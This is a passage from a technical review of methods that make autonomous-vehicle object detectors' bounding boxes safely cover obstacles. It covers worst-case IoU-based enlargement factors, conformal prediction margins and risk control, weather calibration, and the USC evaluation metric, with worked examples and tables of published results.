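3. Let x be the width of I. G is at most x/α wide and contains I, so it extends at most x/α − x beyond I on either side. To reach that far, the half-width of I has to grow from x/2 to x/2 + x/α − x, which is 2/α − 1 times as much, or (2 − α)/α. The same holds for the height, so enlarging I by k covers G.
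4. P contains I, and this remains true if both grow by k about their own centres. Growth multiplies the difference between their half-widths by k but leaves the distance between their centres unchanged. The enlarged P therefore contains the enlarged I, which contains G.

No smaller factor works in every case. Suppose a car spans 0 to 4 metres, and the predicted box has the right height but spans only 0 to 2 metres. The IoU is 0.5, so k is 3. The box is centred at 1 metre, and the enlarged box extends 3 metres to either side, from −2 to 4 metres, so it just reaches the far end of the car. A factor of 2.9 would leave 10 centimetres of the car uncovered.

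The enlarged box also blocks 2 metres of free road, from −2 to 0. Extending only the far end would have been enough, but the software cannot determine which end is wrong. Enlarging a correct box blocks even more free road. If the detector had predicted 0 to 4 metres, the enlarged box would span −4 to 8 metres and have nine times the area of the true box.

A developer can also use the formula to find the minimum IoU for a given enlargement factor k, which is 2/(1 + k). Enlarging every box by a factor of 1.5, for example, is enough only if the IoU never falls below 0.8.

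### How much simulated cars needed

Schuster and colleagues compared this bound with measured factors, using images from the driving simulator CARLA. The dataset has 820 training and 208 test images, with labels for cars, trucks, bikes, motorbikes, traffic lights and traffic signs. They took YOLOv5s, a small camera detector already trained on COCO, and trained it further on 738 of the training images, keeping the other 82 for validation. They then measured how much wider the predicted boxes for cars in the training data had to be. The table shows the results for boxes whose IoU was at least α.

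| α | Worst-case bound | Measured maximum | Measured mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19.000 | 4.400 | 1.083 | 0.176 |
| 0.3 | 5.667 | 2.360 | 1.078 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 2.261 | 1.075 | 0.118 |
| 0.7 | 1.857 | 1.588 | 1.057 | 0.078 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 | 0.030 |

At α = 0.5, the average box needed only 7.5% more width, while the bound adds 200%. But the worst box needed 126% more, which is ten standard deviations above the mean and would practically never occur in a Gaussian distribution. Schuster and colleagues also list the mean plus six standard deviations, a factor of 1.780, which would have left part of at least one training car uncovered. For distributions of any shape, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that fewer than 2.78% of boxes lie more than six standard deviations from the mean, provided the measured mean and variance are the true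 ones.

The measured maximum depends on very few boxes. It was 2.360 at every IoU threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 but 4.400 at 0.1, because of one or more boxes with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.2. A different sample of about 800 images could easily have given another maximum. *Statistical Guarantees for Safe 2D Object Detection Post-processing* (Seferis, Burton and colleagues, 2023) later used calibration data to obtain a guaranteed error rate.

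### Counting the planner's buffer

A planner that always keeps some distance from a box already does part of the enlargement. If it adds a buffer X on each side of a box of width W, the post-processor's factor can fall to

k − 2X/W,

but not below 1. A buffer of fixed width matters less for a wide box than for a narrow one, so Schuster and colleagues use the largest width that a car can have. They take the largest car to be 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, based on German traffic law. It looks widest when its diagonal lies across the camera's view, and the diagonal is √(7² + 2.5²), or 7.43 metres. With a 50-centimetre buffer, the factor for α = 0.5 falls from 3.0 to

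3.0 − 2 · 0.5 / 7.43 ≈ 2.87.

If the software took into account that a box was only 1.8 metres wide, as for a car seen from behind, the factor could fall to 2.44. A longer vehicle that the detector has classified as a car exceeds the assumed maximum width, but the effect is small. If the detector gave a 16-metre truck a box of half its length, the enlarged box and the buffer together would be only a few centimetres too short.

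Even a generous buffer can't replace the post-processor unless the boxes are already good. At α = 0.9, a buffer of about 0.82 metres is enough without enlarging the boxes, but at α = 0.5 it would have to be 7.43 metres.

The calculation uses the entire 50-centimetre buffer to cover errors in the box. A safety analysis that also relies on the same buffer for braking and positioning errors counts it more than once. The software also has to convert the buffer from metres to pixels, which requires the object's distance. Schuster and colleagues simplify the conversion by assuming flat ground.

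### When the premises fail

The theorem covers only objects that the detector has found. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects to future work.

For the objects that the detector finds, the IoU must never fall below α. The vehicle can't check this while driving, because it has no true boxes to compare with. Testers can check it on labelled images, but the usual matching procedure makes the check circular. At a threshold of 0.5, all matches have an IoU of at least 0.5 by definition, and boxes that violate this requirement appear only in the counts of false and missed objects. The CARLA data contain at least one such box, which had to be widened by a factor of 4.4 to cover the car, so a factor of 3 would not have been enough.

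Mathematical limits on a detector's errors could in principle support the premise. *COMMIT* (2024), which certifies multi-sensor detectors against certain attacks, derives a minimum 3D IoU from upper and lower limits on each box parameter. But a developer who knows these limits doesn't need the IoU, because the limits already determine how far each side of the box has to move.

The theorem also guarantees only that the enlarged box contains the label. To complete their formal argument, Cheng and colleagues had to assume that every label contains the whole pedestrian. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* that labels of fast vehicles can fall far short of this standard. A lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to scan its surroundings, and a car at 30 m/s moves 3 metres in that time.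 If annotators fit the box to points recorded early or late in the scan, the box is in the wrong place at the moment it is meant to describe.

Justo Miro and colleagues corrected the labels in ten driving sequences from each of three datasets by fitting a plausible path to each moving object. The original boxes were up to 2.5 metres from the corrected ones, mostly along the direction of travel. The differences increased with the object's speed but not with its distance from the ego vehicle. They chose the ten fastest sequences from one of the datasets, so typical labels are probably more accurate.

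Suppose the label of a 4.5-metre car is 1 metre too far forward, and the detector has learned to reproduce it exactly. The measured IoU is 1, but the IoU with the car itself is 3.5/5.5, or 0.64. A developer who relied on the measured value would conclude that the box didn't need enlarging.

### From the image to the road

A detection can have a high IoU in the image despite a large error in distance. If the detector places the rear of a car at 21 metres instead of 20, the predicted and true rectangles have an IoU of about 0.9. Enlarging the predicted rectangle by a factor of 1.222 encloses the car in the image, but the distance passed to the planner is still a metre too long. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, therefore criticise the enlargement methods for working only in the image plane.

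Schuster and colleagues left the extension to 3D open. For cuboids that all face the same way, their proof works almost unchanged. The intersection is again a cuboid, the product of three ratios is at most 1/α, and k is the same for a given α. However, the same precision in each dimension gives a lower IoU in 3D. *Multi-view X-ray R-CNN* (2018), a paper on detecting objects in X-ray images, calculates that a relative shift that gives an IoU of 0.5 in 2D gives 0.374 in 3D if it occurs in all three dimensions. At this lower IoU, k rises from 3 to 4.35, and the enlarged box covers 19 times as much ground as the original.

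Real vehicles also face different ways, so the intersection is no longer a simple rectangle and the proof fails. Suppose a square object measures 2 metres from corner to corner, with one corner pointing straight at the ego vehicle. The predicted box faces the ego vehicle squarely, is 1.5 metres wide and 0.75 metres long, and begins 0.75 metres behind that corner. The IoU is 0.515, which gives a factor of 2.88, but the box needs a factor of 3 to reach the corner. The enlarged box therefore leaves a tip only 4 centimetres deep uncovered on the side facing the ego vehicle.

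Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, had already dealt with rotation by limiting each error separately instead of using the IoU. The method applies to boxes in the bird's-eye view from the lidar detector PIXOR. Let the position be off by at most δx and δy, the true length and width be at most L and W, and the heading be off by an angle φ. For a predicted box of length l and width w, the margins

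√(δx² + δy²) + ½ (L cos φ + W sin φ − l) at each end and

√(δx² + δy²) + ½ (W cos φ + L sin φ − w) on each side

are enough if they use the largest values that any permitted φ produces.

For example, a predicted box of 4.5 by 1.8 metres might have position errors of 20 centimetres in each direction and a heading error of up to 10 degrees, and the true size might be up to 5% larger. Covering these errors requires margins of about 52 centimetres at each end and 72 centimetres on each side, which enlarges the box to 5.5 by 3.2 metres. The sides need more because turning a long car by 10 degrees moves its ends sideways by about 40 centimetres.

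Cheng trains the detector with a loss that falls to zero once every error is within its tolerance. The guarantee holds only for labelled examples where the loss is zero, so it doesn't automatically extend to new scenes.

Non-maximum suppression could also delete a box that satisfies the guarantee and keep a worse one with higher confidence. Cheng replaces it with "non-max-inclusion", which builds one box around all the duplicates. On KITTI, a single vehicle could have up to 20 overlapping boxes. Enclosing them could increase the width by 60% and the length by 30%, though Cheng describes the prototype as not optimal.

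3D boxes can also be enlarged by a fixed factor solely to improve accuracy. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) makes a roadside lidar detector's boxes around people 10% longer and wider, but does not guarantee that they enclose the whole person. On a pedestrian box 70 centimetres wide, this adds 3.5 centimetres on each side.

### What the larger boxes cost

The worst-case factor of 3 for α = 0.5 would be unusable in ordinary traffic if applied to boxes on the ground plane. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car in the next lane are each 1.8 metres wide and centred in lanes 3.5 metres wide, which leaves a gap of 1.7 metres between them. Tripling the car's width adds 1.8 metres on each side, so even a perfectly predicted box would overlap the ego vehicle by 10 centimetres, and the planner would treat ordinary driving in the next lane as a collision. With the measured maximum factor of 2.261,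 a gap of 57 centimetres would remain.

A fixed factor also adds the least to boxes that are too short. At k = 3, a correct box for a 12-metre truck grows by 12 metres at each end, while a box that covers only half the truck grows by 6. The margins in Cheng's method hardly depend on the size of the predicted box, so they avoid much of this problem.

Cheng treats false obstacles as a matter of performance rather than safety in automated vehicles, but as critical to safety in driver-assistance systems such as automatic emergency braking, where they can cause rear-end collisions. Missed objects matter more when no human driver is supervising the system to compensate for them. But the driver behind faces the same sudden stop whether or not a human supervises the system, as the collision with Zoox's test vehicle in Las Vegas illustrates.

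Carmakers have used the same risk to oppose strict braking rules. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) quotes an industry petition against parts of a US rule that requires automatic emergency braking in all new vehicles by September 2029. The petitioners predicted "new incremental rear-end collisions" from vehicles that comply. This is a forecast from an industry that had an interest in a weaker rule.

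Neither the 2021 nor the 2022 paper tests the enlarged boxes with a planner, so they don't show how often a vehicle would brake for empty space. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tests enlarged 3D boxes with a planner, on a four-legged robot indoors. It uses a margin set from calibration data, and reports up to 40% more safety with only modest reductions in how often the robot completed its task. But the obstacles did not move and nobody was following close behind the robot, so the experiment is weak evidence about the dangers of sudden braking on a road.

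A developer can limit the drawbacks by enlarging boxes only where a collision could be imminent. Cheng applies the strict requirements only in a critical area near the ego vehicle, which in the experiment extended 30 metres ahead and 15 metres to each side. That would not help with the car in the next lane, and 30 metres is too short for fast driving. Braking from 100 km/h at 6 m/s² takes about 64 metres, so the vehicle would have to start braking before the truck's box was enlarged.

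## Margins with a statistical guarantee

Worst-case enlargement makes every box large enough to cover errors that almost never occur. Conformal prediction instead uses labelled data to find a margin that keeps the error rate to a level the developer accepts, such as 10%. It doesn't require retraining the detector or assuming that the errors follow a bell curve, but the labelled data and the new data must be exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

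### The 90th smallest of 99 errors

The usual version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration data, which are labelled images not used in training. The developer runs the detector on these images, matches its boxes to the true ones, and records the error for each edge, which is how far the true edge lies outside the predicted edge. The error is negative if the true edge lies inside the predicted box.

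Suppose a developer has 99 matched boxes and wants a 90% probability of covering the right-hand edge of a new object. The margin is then the 90th smallest of the 99 errors for that edge. If that error is 12 pixels, the software moves the right-hand edge of every new box outwards by 12 pixels.

To see why this works, add the unknown error of the new box to the other 99. If all 100 errors are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The margin is large enough whenever the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. For n calibration boxes and an accepted error rate α, the margin is the

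⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A guarantee of 99% would use the largest of the 99 errors, and a guarantee of 99.9% would need at least 999 boxes.

But a box has four edges, so if each margin fails for 10% of objects, up to 40% of boxes could have at least one margin that is too small. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error among the edges, which leaves 2.5% for each. Since 97.5% of 100 rounds up to 98, the margin for each edge is the 98th smallest error, the second largest of the 99. Each edge then fails at most 2% of the time, so the enlarged box contains the whole true box with a probability of at least 92%. The drawback is that two unusual boxes out of 99 can determine a margin.

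Another option is to keep only the largest of the four errors for each box, and use the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as the margin on every side. This covers the whole box 90% of the time without dividing the allowed 10% error rate among the four sides. But if the detector tends to cut off pedestrians' feet, their heads get the same extra margin. Separate margins avoid this. *TriCCOT* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in space, points out that they can differ in sign as well as size. An edge that the detector usually places too far out can therefore move inwards, which isn't possible with a fixed enlargement factor.

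Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, compared the two options on railway signals in 3,414 images from 41 videos of French railway lines. They matched boxes at an IoU of at least 0.3 and measured enlargement by "stretch", the square root of the ratio of enlarged to original area. For the detector DiffusionDet, dividing the error among the edges gave an average stretch of 1.88 and covered 96% of the matched signals. Using the largest error gave an average stretch of 1.53 and covered 92%. The worst-case factor at this IoU would have been 5.67.

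With another detector, DETR, the largest-error method covered 99% of the signals, although in theory the rate should be barely above 90%. The calibration images may have been harder than the test images, in which case the two sets were not exchangeable. Here the difference only made the boxes larger than necessary, but calibration images easier than the test images would have made them too small.

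### Fixed margins and scaled margins

A fixed margin of 20 pixels on each side triples the width of a distant pedestrian 20 pixels wide, but makes little difference to a bus that fills half the image. Andéol and colleagues note that Florence de Grancey's group, which had earlier applied conformal prediction to pedestrians, still preferred fixed margins because margins proportional to the size of the box become too large for people close to the vehicle.

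A probabilistic detector offers a third choice, because it outputs a σ for each edge. The developer divides each calibration error by its σ and takes the quantile of these ratios. If the result is 2, an edge with a σ of 5 pixels gets a margin of 10 pixels, and one with a σ of 20 pixels gets 40. The σ values don't have to be calibrated. If they are all half as large as they should be, the ratios double and the margins stay the same. But if σ is too small only for an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, that vehicle gets too small a margin.

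*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed margins with margins scaled by the spread of an ensemble's predictions. On street images from BDD100K, both reached the 90% coverage target overall. The fixed margins covered large objects much less often than small ones. Scaling made coverage more even across object sizes, but the margins were slightly wider on average. A third method trained the detector to predict a lower and an upper limit for each edge, then shifted these limits using the calibration errors. It also made coverage more even, though less than the ensemble did.

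They also tested the uncertainties of ordinary probabilistic detectors without conformal correction. On COCO, with a target of 90%, the intervals from an ensemble of five networks contained all four edges of only 21% of the objects, and those from Gaussian YOLOv3 only 8%. Fixed conformal margins reached 88%, but their intervals were about 55 pixels wide, compared with 12 for the ensemble and 7 for Gaussian YOLOv3.

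*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* made a similar comparison on driving data in 2026, but took σ from the variance that a single network predicts instead of the spread of an ensemble. The researchers trained one detector on KITTI and another on BDD100K. They also tested the second detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. For each dataset, they used 80% of the predictions to set the margins and 20% to test them, over 100 random splits. The table gives the IoU between the enlarged box and the true box.

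| Dataset (predictions) | Margin | All four edges covered (%) | IoU (%) | Change in interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (1,589) | Fixed | 75 | 75.0 | – |
| KITTI | Scaled | 72 | 80.4 | −18% |
| BDD100K (37,189) | Fixed | 74 | 43.2 | – |
| BDD100K | Scaled | 72 | 46.2 | −8% |
| CODA (4,931) | Fixed | 72 | 44.8 | – |
| CODA | Scaled | 70 | 50.6 | −11% |

The coverage rates look low because the researchers accepted an error of 10% for each edge, which guarantees only 60% coverage for the whole box. Even so, the boxes on BDD100K are large. If an enlarged box contains the object, an IoU of 43% means the box has about 2.3 times the object's area.

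Fixed margins cover slightly more boxes than scaled margins, but this is not necessarily an advantage. Each edge fails about 10% of the time with either method, so there are on average about 0.4 failed edges per box. On KITTI, these failures fall in 25% of the boxes with fixed margins and 28% with scaled margins. A fixed margin probably fails on several edges of the same difficult object, for which a planner would most need the extra room.

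Most of the improvement came from using σ at all. Recalibrating σ beforehand added little, which is expected if the quantile already corrects any uniform error in σ.

The test on CODA is less demanding than it looks because, although the detector was trained on other data, the margins were computed from CODA itself. It therefore doesn't show how well margins computed from ordinary street scenes would work in unusual ones.

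Like the fixed enlargement factors, all these margins apply to boxes in the image, so they don't correct errors in distance. Timans and colleagues note that their method extends easily to 3D boxes because it treats each coordinate separately. But a 3D box is described by seven numbers instead of four, so dividing a 10% error rate among them leaves 1.4% for each. With 99 calibration boxes, each margin would then have to be the largest error in the calibration data.

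### A margin for each class

Trailers vary more in length than cars, so one margin for all classes tends to be too small for trailers. The developer can instead calibrate each class separately, which gives a 90% guarantee for trailers as well as for cars. Each class then needs enough examples, and *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* cites a recommendation of about 1,000, which its own datasets didn't reach for every class. On KITTI, calibrating by class reduced the interval score by a further 3% for fixed margins and 8% for scaled ones.

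In operation, the software has to choose the margin by the predicted class, so a truck mistaken for a car gets a car's margin. To address this, Timans and colleagues first use conformal prediction to build a set of possible classes that contains the right one 99% of the time. They then apply the largest margin of any class in the set. If a car needs 15 pixels, a truck needs 40 and the set contains both, the box gets 40.

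They calculate the combined guarantee as 0.99 · 0.9, or 89.1%, which assumes that the two steps fail independently. That assumption is doubtful, since a half-hidden object is hard both to classify and to measure, but it makes little difference. In the worst case, the two steps never fail together, so their error rates add up to 11% and the guarantee is 89%.

The 2026 study tested the two steps on KITTI, where its detector classified more than 99% of objects correctly. With an accepted error of 5% per edge, the guaranteed coverage for the whole box was about 79%, and the measured coverage was 88% with either kind of margin. The IoU was 59% with fixed margins and 70% with scaled ones. The study did not test the two steps on BDD100K or CODA, where less certain classifications would have produced larger sets and so larger boxes.

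### Limiting the average loss

Coverage counts a box that omits one column of pixels as a failure, just like a box that omits half the pedestrian. Conformal risk control lets the developer choose a loss that distinguishes them, and limits its average. For each calibration image i, the developer calculates the loss Lᵢ(λ) that remains after adding a margin λ to the boxes. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

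(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss and stands in for the unknown loss on the next image. With 99 images, a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 10%, the losses on the calibration images may add up to at most 9. If each image contains one object and the loss is either 0 or 1, the margin may fail on nine of the 99 images. It is therefore the 90th smallest error again.

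Two losses are common for boxes. The box-wise loss is the share of objects in an image that the enlarged boxes don't fully contain. The pixel-wise loss is the share of an object's area that the boxes leave uncovered, averaged over the objects in the image. If the boxes cover three of an image's four objects fully and 80% of the fourth, the box-wise loss is 25% and the pixel-wise loss is 5%.

The pixel-wise loss leads to much smaller boxes, but it is a weak basis for avoiding collisions. A limit of 5% allows the boxes to leave 5% of every object's area uncovered, or one object in 20 completely uncovered. Like the IoU, the loss also does not depend on which side of a truck is uncovered.

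The guarantee requires that the loss never rises as λ increases. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the paper that introduced the method, proves that without this condition the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the developer sets. Developers can restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the highest value it takes at that λ or any larger one, but this can make the margins much larger if the original loss goes up and down a lot.

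*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with a less cautious one that smooths out the rises only in the average over all images. The less cautious one gives a lower curve but lacks the usual correction for the unknown next image. According to *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026), a steadily falling loss matters because it makes the procedure stable, meaning roughly that adding one data point can't make the result much worse. The proof can start from stability instead, so it could also cover procedures that are stable for other reasons.

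### Calibrating confidence, position and class in sequence

The margin is not the only setting that determines what a planner receives. Before anything else, the software discards boxes below a confidence threshold, and no margin can bring back a discarded box. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, therefore calibrate the threshold as well:

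1. They choose the highest confidence threshold that keeps enough boxes. The strict version of the loss is 1 if an image has fewer boxes than objects. The milder version is the shortfall as a share of the objects, so four boxes for five objects give a loss of 0.2.
2. With the threshold fixed, they match each true object to a predicted box and find the smallest margin that keeps the box-wise or pixel-wise loss within its limit.
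3. They also find the smallest set of classes per object that contains the right class often enough.

Using the same images for all the steps would normally undermine the guarantee, because the margin depends on a threshold that those images have influenced. The solution is to calculate two thresholds, one for the case where the next image is a complete failure and one for the case where it has no loss. With 2,500 images and a limit of 2%, the calibration losses may total at most 49.02 in the first case and 50.02 in the second.

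The vehicle uses the first threshold, but the developer calibrates the margin with the second, which keeps fewer boxes. If extra boxes can only reduce the loss, a margin that is large enough for the second threshold is also large enough for the first. In practice, an extra box can increase the loss because a true object may be matched to it instead of to a better box. The software therefore uses the remedy for non-monotone losses here.

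Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They allowed a loss of 2% for the number of boxes and 5% each for position and class. With the detector DETR, the measured losses were within or very close to these limits. The lowest average stretch was 1.58 for the box-wise loss and 1.06 for the pixel-wise loss. The smallest class sets contained about one class per object.

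No single configuration achieved both small boxes and small class sets. The result depends heavily on the rule for matching objects to predictions.

| Matching rule | Stretch | Classes per object |
|---|---|---|
| Margin needed to contain the object | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Probability of the right class | 15.24 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of the two | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Generalized IoU, a variant of IoU | 29.15 | 46.8 |

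COCO has 80 classes, so a set of 44 is almost useless, and so is a box 15 times too long and 15 times too high. The first rule is the obvious choice for avoiding collisions. The mixture might suit a planner that also has to predict how the object will move.

The method also puts no limit on false detections. Andéol and colleagues explain that the share of correct boxes rises and falls too irregularly with the threshold for their remedy to work. At these settings, the method kept between 19 and 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss for the number of boxes.

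They also report that another detector, YOLOv8, needed far larger margins than DETR. This was probably due to a software error. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, repeated four of the YOLOv8 experiments with the official code and got smaller stretches every time, for example 1.24 instead of 4.54. They found that the code misplaces the boxes when it processes several images of different sizes together. The detector's average precision was 45.1% with one image at a time but only 10.7% with eight. When they repeated one experiment on a smaller sample in batches of eight, the stretch rose to 4.70, close to the published value.

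The guarantee held in both cases. Conformal methods compensate for misplaced boxes by enlarging them, so a correct coverage rate is no evidence that the detector works properly. Developers also have to check the size of the margins.

### Fog and darkness

Taylor and colleagues then used the first step of the sequential method to study bad weather. They calibrated the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x but didn't add margins to the boxes. For each image, their loss is the share of objects that no detection above the threshold matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. They limited the average loss to 20%.

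On DAWN, a collection of real traffic images in fog, rain, sand and snow, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog when it used a single threshold for all conditions. The miss rate exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. With a separate threshold for each condition, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects, but made 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

Results were worse at night. On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear-day images missed between 28% and 36% of objects in night images. Setting separate thresholds for night images brought the miss rate back to the 20% limit, but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, too many for a car to brake for all of them and still drive normally. No threshold could achieve a much lower limit, because the detector missed between 11% and 18% of objects even when it kept almost every box.

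The vehicle would also have to recognise the weather to choose the right threshold, and the researchers' camera-based methods could not reliably identify fog. The researchers therefore propose a rule that doesn't require identifying the weather. The software estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object and keeps the box if p is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false detections the developer would accept to avoid one miss. If λ is 10, the software keeps every box with a probability of at least 9.1%.

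This rule has no guarantee yet, though Taylor and colleagues plan to add one. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities. In the fog images, 17% of the boxes with probabilities near the 9.1% cutoff were real, so the rule discards some boxes that it should keep.

### Missed objects

Most of the coverage rates above apply only to objects the detector found. If it finds 80 of 100 pedestrians and the margins cover 90% of those, about 72 of the 100 are fully inside a box. The guarantee holds, but about 28 pedestrians are partly or completely uncovered.

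Calculating margins only from matched boxes can make a poor detector look good. In the railway study, the original version of YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision of the detectors (23%), yet needed smaller margins for its matched boxes than DETR or DiffusionDet. It reported few signals, mostly ones that were easy to locate. After further training on railway images, its stretch was 1.33 for matched boxes. With the box-wise loss over whole images, which also counts missed signals, its stretch rose to 13.06, compared with 3.36 for DETR after similar training.

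The box-wise and pixel-wise losses include missed objects because they start from the true objects in each image and count an image without any predicted boxes as a complete failure. With these losses, no margin could meet the 10% limit for the original versions of YOLOv5m and DETR, because too many images with signals had no predicted boxes to enlarge.

If an image has at least one box, the calibration can cover a missed object by enlarging another object's box. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian standing 200 pixels to the right of a detected car. Covering the pedestrian then takes a margin of at least 200 pixels, and if such cases are common enough, every box in every image gets that margin. This helps explain why the stretch can jump when the developer tightens the limit only slightly.

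The sequential method's box-counting losses are easier to satisfy, but they don't depend on where the boxes are. Two boxes on the same car satisfy them even if a pedestrian beside it goes undetected. The loss in the weather study requires a matching box for each object, but with a threshold of 0.5, that box can still leave half the object uncovered.

### Averages and repeated frames

A 90% guarantee is an average over all the objects the vehicle might meet, so coverage can be much lower for some groups, such as pedestrians at night. Calibrating separately for each group helps only the groups that the developer has identified in advance. Both Timans and colleagues and Andéol and colleagues (2025) cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions about the data.

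The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have collected. With 99 calibration boxes, the true coverage rate of a margin computed from one set typically lies between 87% and 93%, and with 999 boxes between 89% and 91%. Learn then Test, a related method, limits the probability that the calibration set produces a margin with too little coverage.

These figures assume independent boxes, but a detector makes much the same error in successive frames of the same truck. If the developer treats 600 such frames as separate examples, the margin will fit that truck and may be far too small for the next one. Splitting the frames at random into calibration and test data hides the problem, because the same truck then appears in both. In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues kept at least five seconds between frames so that the same signal would not appear repeatedly.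 But signals along one line can still look alike, and the weather in a video may hardly change.

Dixit and colleagues avoid the problem in their robot experiments by treating each environment as a single example. An environment's error is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes contain every obstacle from every position the robot could occupy. The guarantee then applies to a whole new environment, not just a single frame. They note that the same calibration works without boxes, for any system that predicts occupied space and has one setting that enlarges the predicted space.

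For a self-driving vehicle, the equivalent example might be a complete drive. The margin would then have to cover the worst error in each drive, so it would be larger than one based on single frames. A 90% guarantee would need at least nine independent drives, and with exactly nine, the margin would be the largest error in any of them.

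## Measuring and training detectors for safe localization

Fixed factors and statistical margins correct boxes after the detector produces them. Developers can also choose or train a detector whose errors tend to fall on the harmless side of an object. For this they need a score that distinguishes a box one metre too far away from a box one metre too near. IoU, PDQ and the Jaccard IoU can't do this because none of them depends on how far the object is from the ego vehicle.

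### Covering the side that faces the vehicle

Liao and colleagues call their requirement Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). The predicted box must enclose the true box as seen from the ego vehicle, and it must be no farther away when measured on the ground. This second condition requires that the predicted box's nearest point be at least as close as the true box's, and that the facing sides of the two boxes, which run from the nearest point to the outermost visible corners, not cross. Without the rule against crossing, a box at the wrong angle could pass with one corner close enough while the rest of its side slants away behind the object's surface.

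USC doesn't require the predicted box to contain the whole object in 3D. A vehicle approaching a truck from behind would hit the rear before it could reach the front, so covering the rear is enough to prevent that collision. Requiring full enclosure would also penalise the detector for a wrong guess about the front end, which no sensor can measure from behind. If the vehicle later pulls out to overtake, more of the truck's side comes into view, and the constraints apply to that side too.

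Few boxes meet the constraints exactly, so Liao and colleagues also measure how close a box comes. In the perspective view they use intersection over ground truth (IoGT), the share of the true rectangle that the predicted one covers:

IoGT = area(P ∩ G) / area(G).

On the ground they compare the distances of three points on each box: the nearest point and the outermost visible corners on the left and right. The ratio for each point is

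min(1, true distance / predicted distance),

and the distance ratio is the geometric mean of the three. The USC score is the product of IoGT and the distance ratio, so it lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the rear of a truck is 20 metres straight ahead, and the predicted box has the right size but begins at 21 metres. The distance ratio is about 20/21, or 0.952. In the image, the predicted rear is 20/21 as wide and as high as the true one, so it covers about 0.9 of the true rectangle. The score is 0.9 × 0.952, or about 0.86. If the box begins at 19 metres instead, its rectangle encloses the truck's, all three points are near enough, and the score is 1.

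The 2026 paper by Liao and colleagues prints the ratio with "max" instead of "min". With that formula, the box at 21 metres would have a distance ratio of 1, and a box at 10 metres would have a ratio of 2. This contradicts the paper's description, in which the ratio reaches its maximum of 1 when no point is too far away. The earlier paper divides the true distance by the larger of the two distances, which is the same as the "min" formula above.

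Averaging the USC scores of the matched boxes in each class, and then over the classes, gives the mean average USC (mAUSC). Missed and false objects don't affect it, so Liao and colleagues combine it with the nuScenes score:

NDS-USC = ½ (NDS + mAUSC).

### What the score lets through

The USC score does not depend on whether the box covers the hidden end of an object. If the detector draws a box only 1 metre long for the 10-metre truck but places the rear doors correctly, the score is still 1. That is acceptable for a vehicle staying behind the truck, but not for one planning to overtake and pull in ahead of it.

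The score is also more lenient than the constraints because it compares only three points. For example, if a square object has one corner pointing at the vehicle from 10 metres away, a long predicted box at a slight angle can enclose the object in the image and have all three points near enough, yet leave about 15 centimetres of that corner uncovered.

The ratio depends on relative error. An error of half a metre lowers it by 9% at a distance of 5 metres but by only 3% at 15 metres. This may explain a result that surprised Liao and colleagues. In their tests of four detectors on nuScenes, mAUSC tended to be higher for objects 10 to 20 metres away than for those within 10 metres, although mAP and NDS fell. They suggest that errors at a distance are often harmless as long as the box covers the object, but the formula would produce some of the increase even if errors in metres stayed the same.

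USC also has no penalty for size, so a developer could raise NDS-USC by enlarging every box. Enlarging a box about its centre affects only the scale error, which can lower NDS by at most 0.1 and so NDS-USC by at most 0.05. The camera detector PGD had an mAUSC of 0.75 in the earlier paper, so boxes big enough to cover everything could raise its NDS-USC by up to 0.12. The vehicle would then brake for a lot of empty road.

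### Twelve detectors and one parking task

The best evidence for NDS-USC comes from a simulation. Liao and colleagues connected camera detectors to an automatic emergency brake in a simulated car that drove itself from a drop-off zone to a parking space. On the way, a pedestrian crossed in front of it. The car braked fully whenever the detector reported an object within braking range. The researchers varied the pedestrian, the walking speed, the timing and the light, and ran 100 simulations for each of 12 detectors. The table shows the absolute correlation between each metric and the collision rate.

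| Metric | Correlation with collision rate |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

Twelve detectors are too few to establish this ranking. Even if they were independent, a measured correlation of 0.806 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.43 to 0.94, which includes the value for NDS-USC. But they were far from independent, since ten were fine-tuned versions of PGD, five for each of two training losses.

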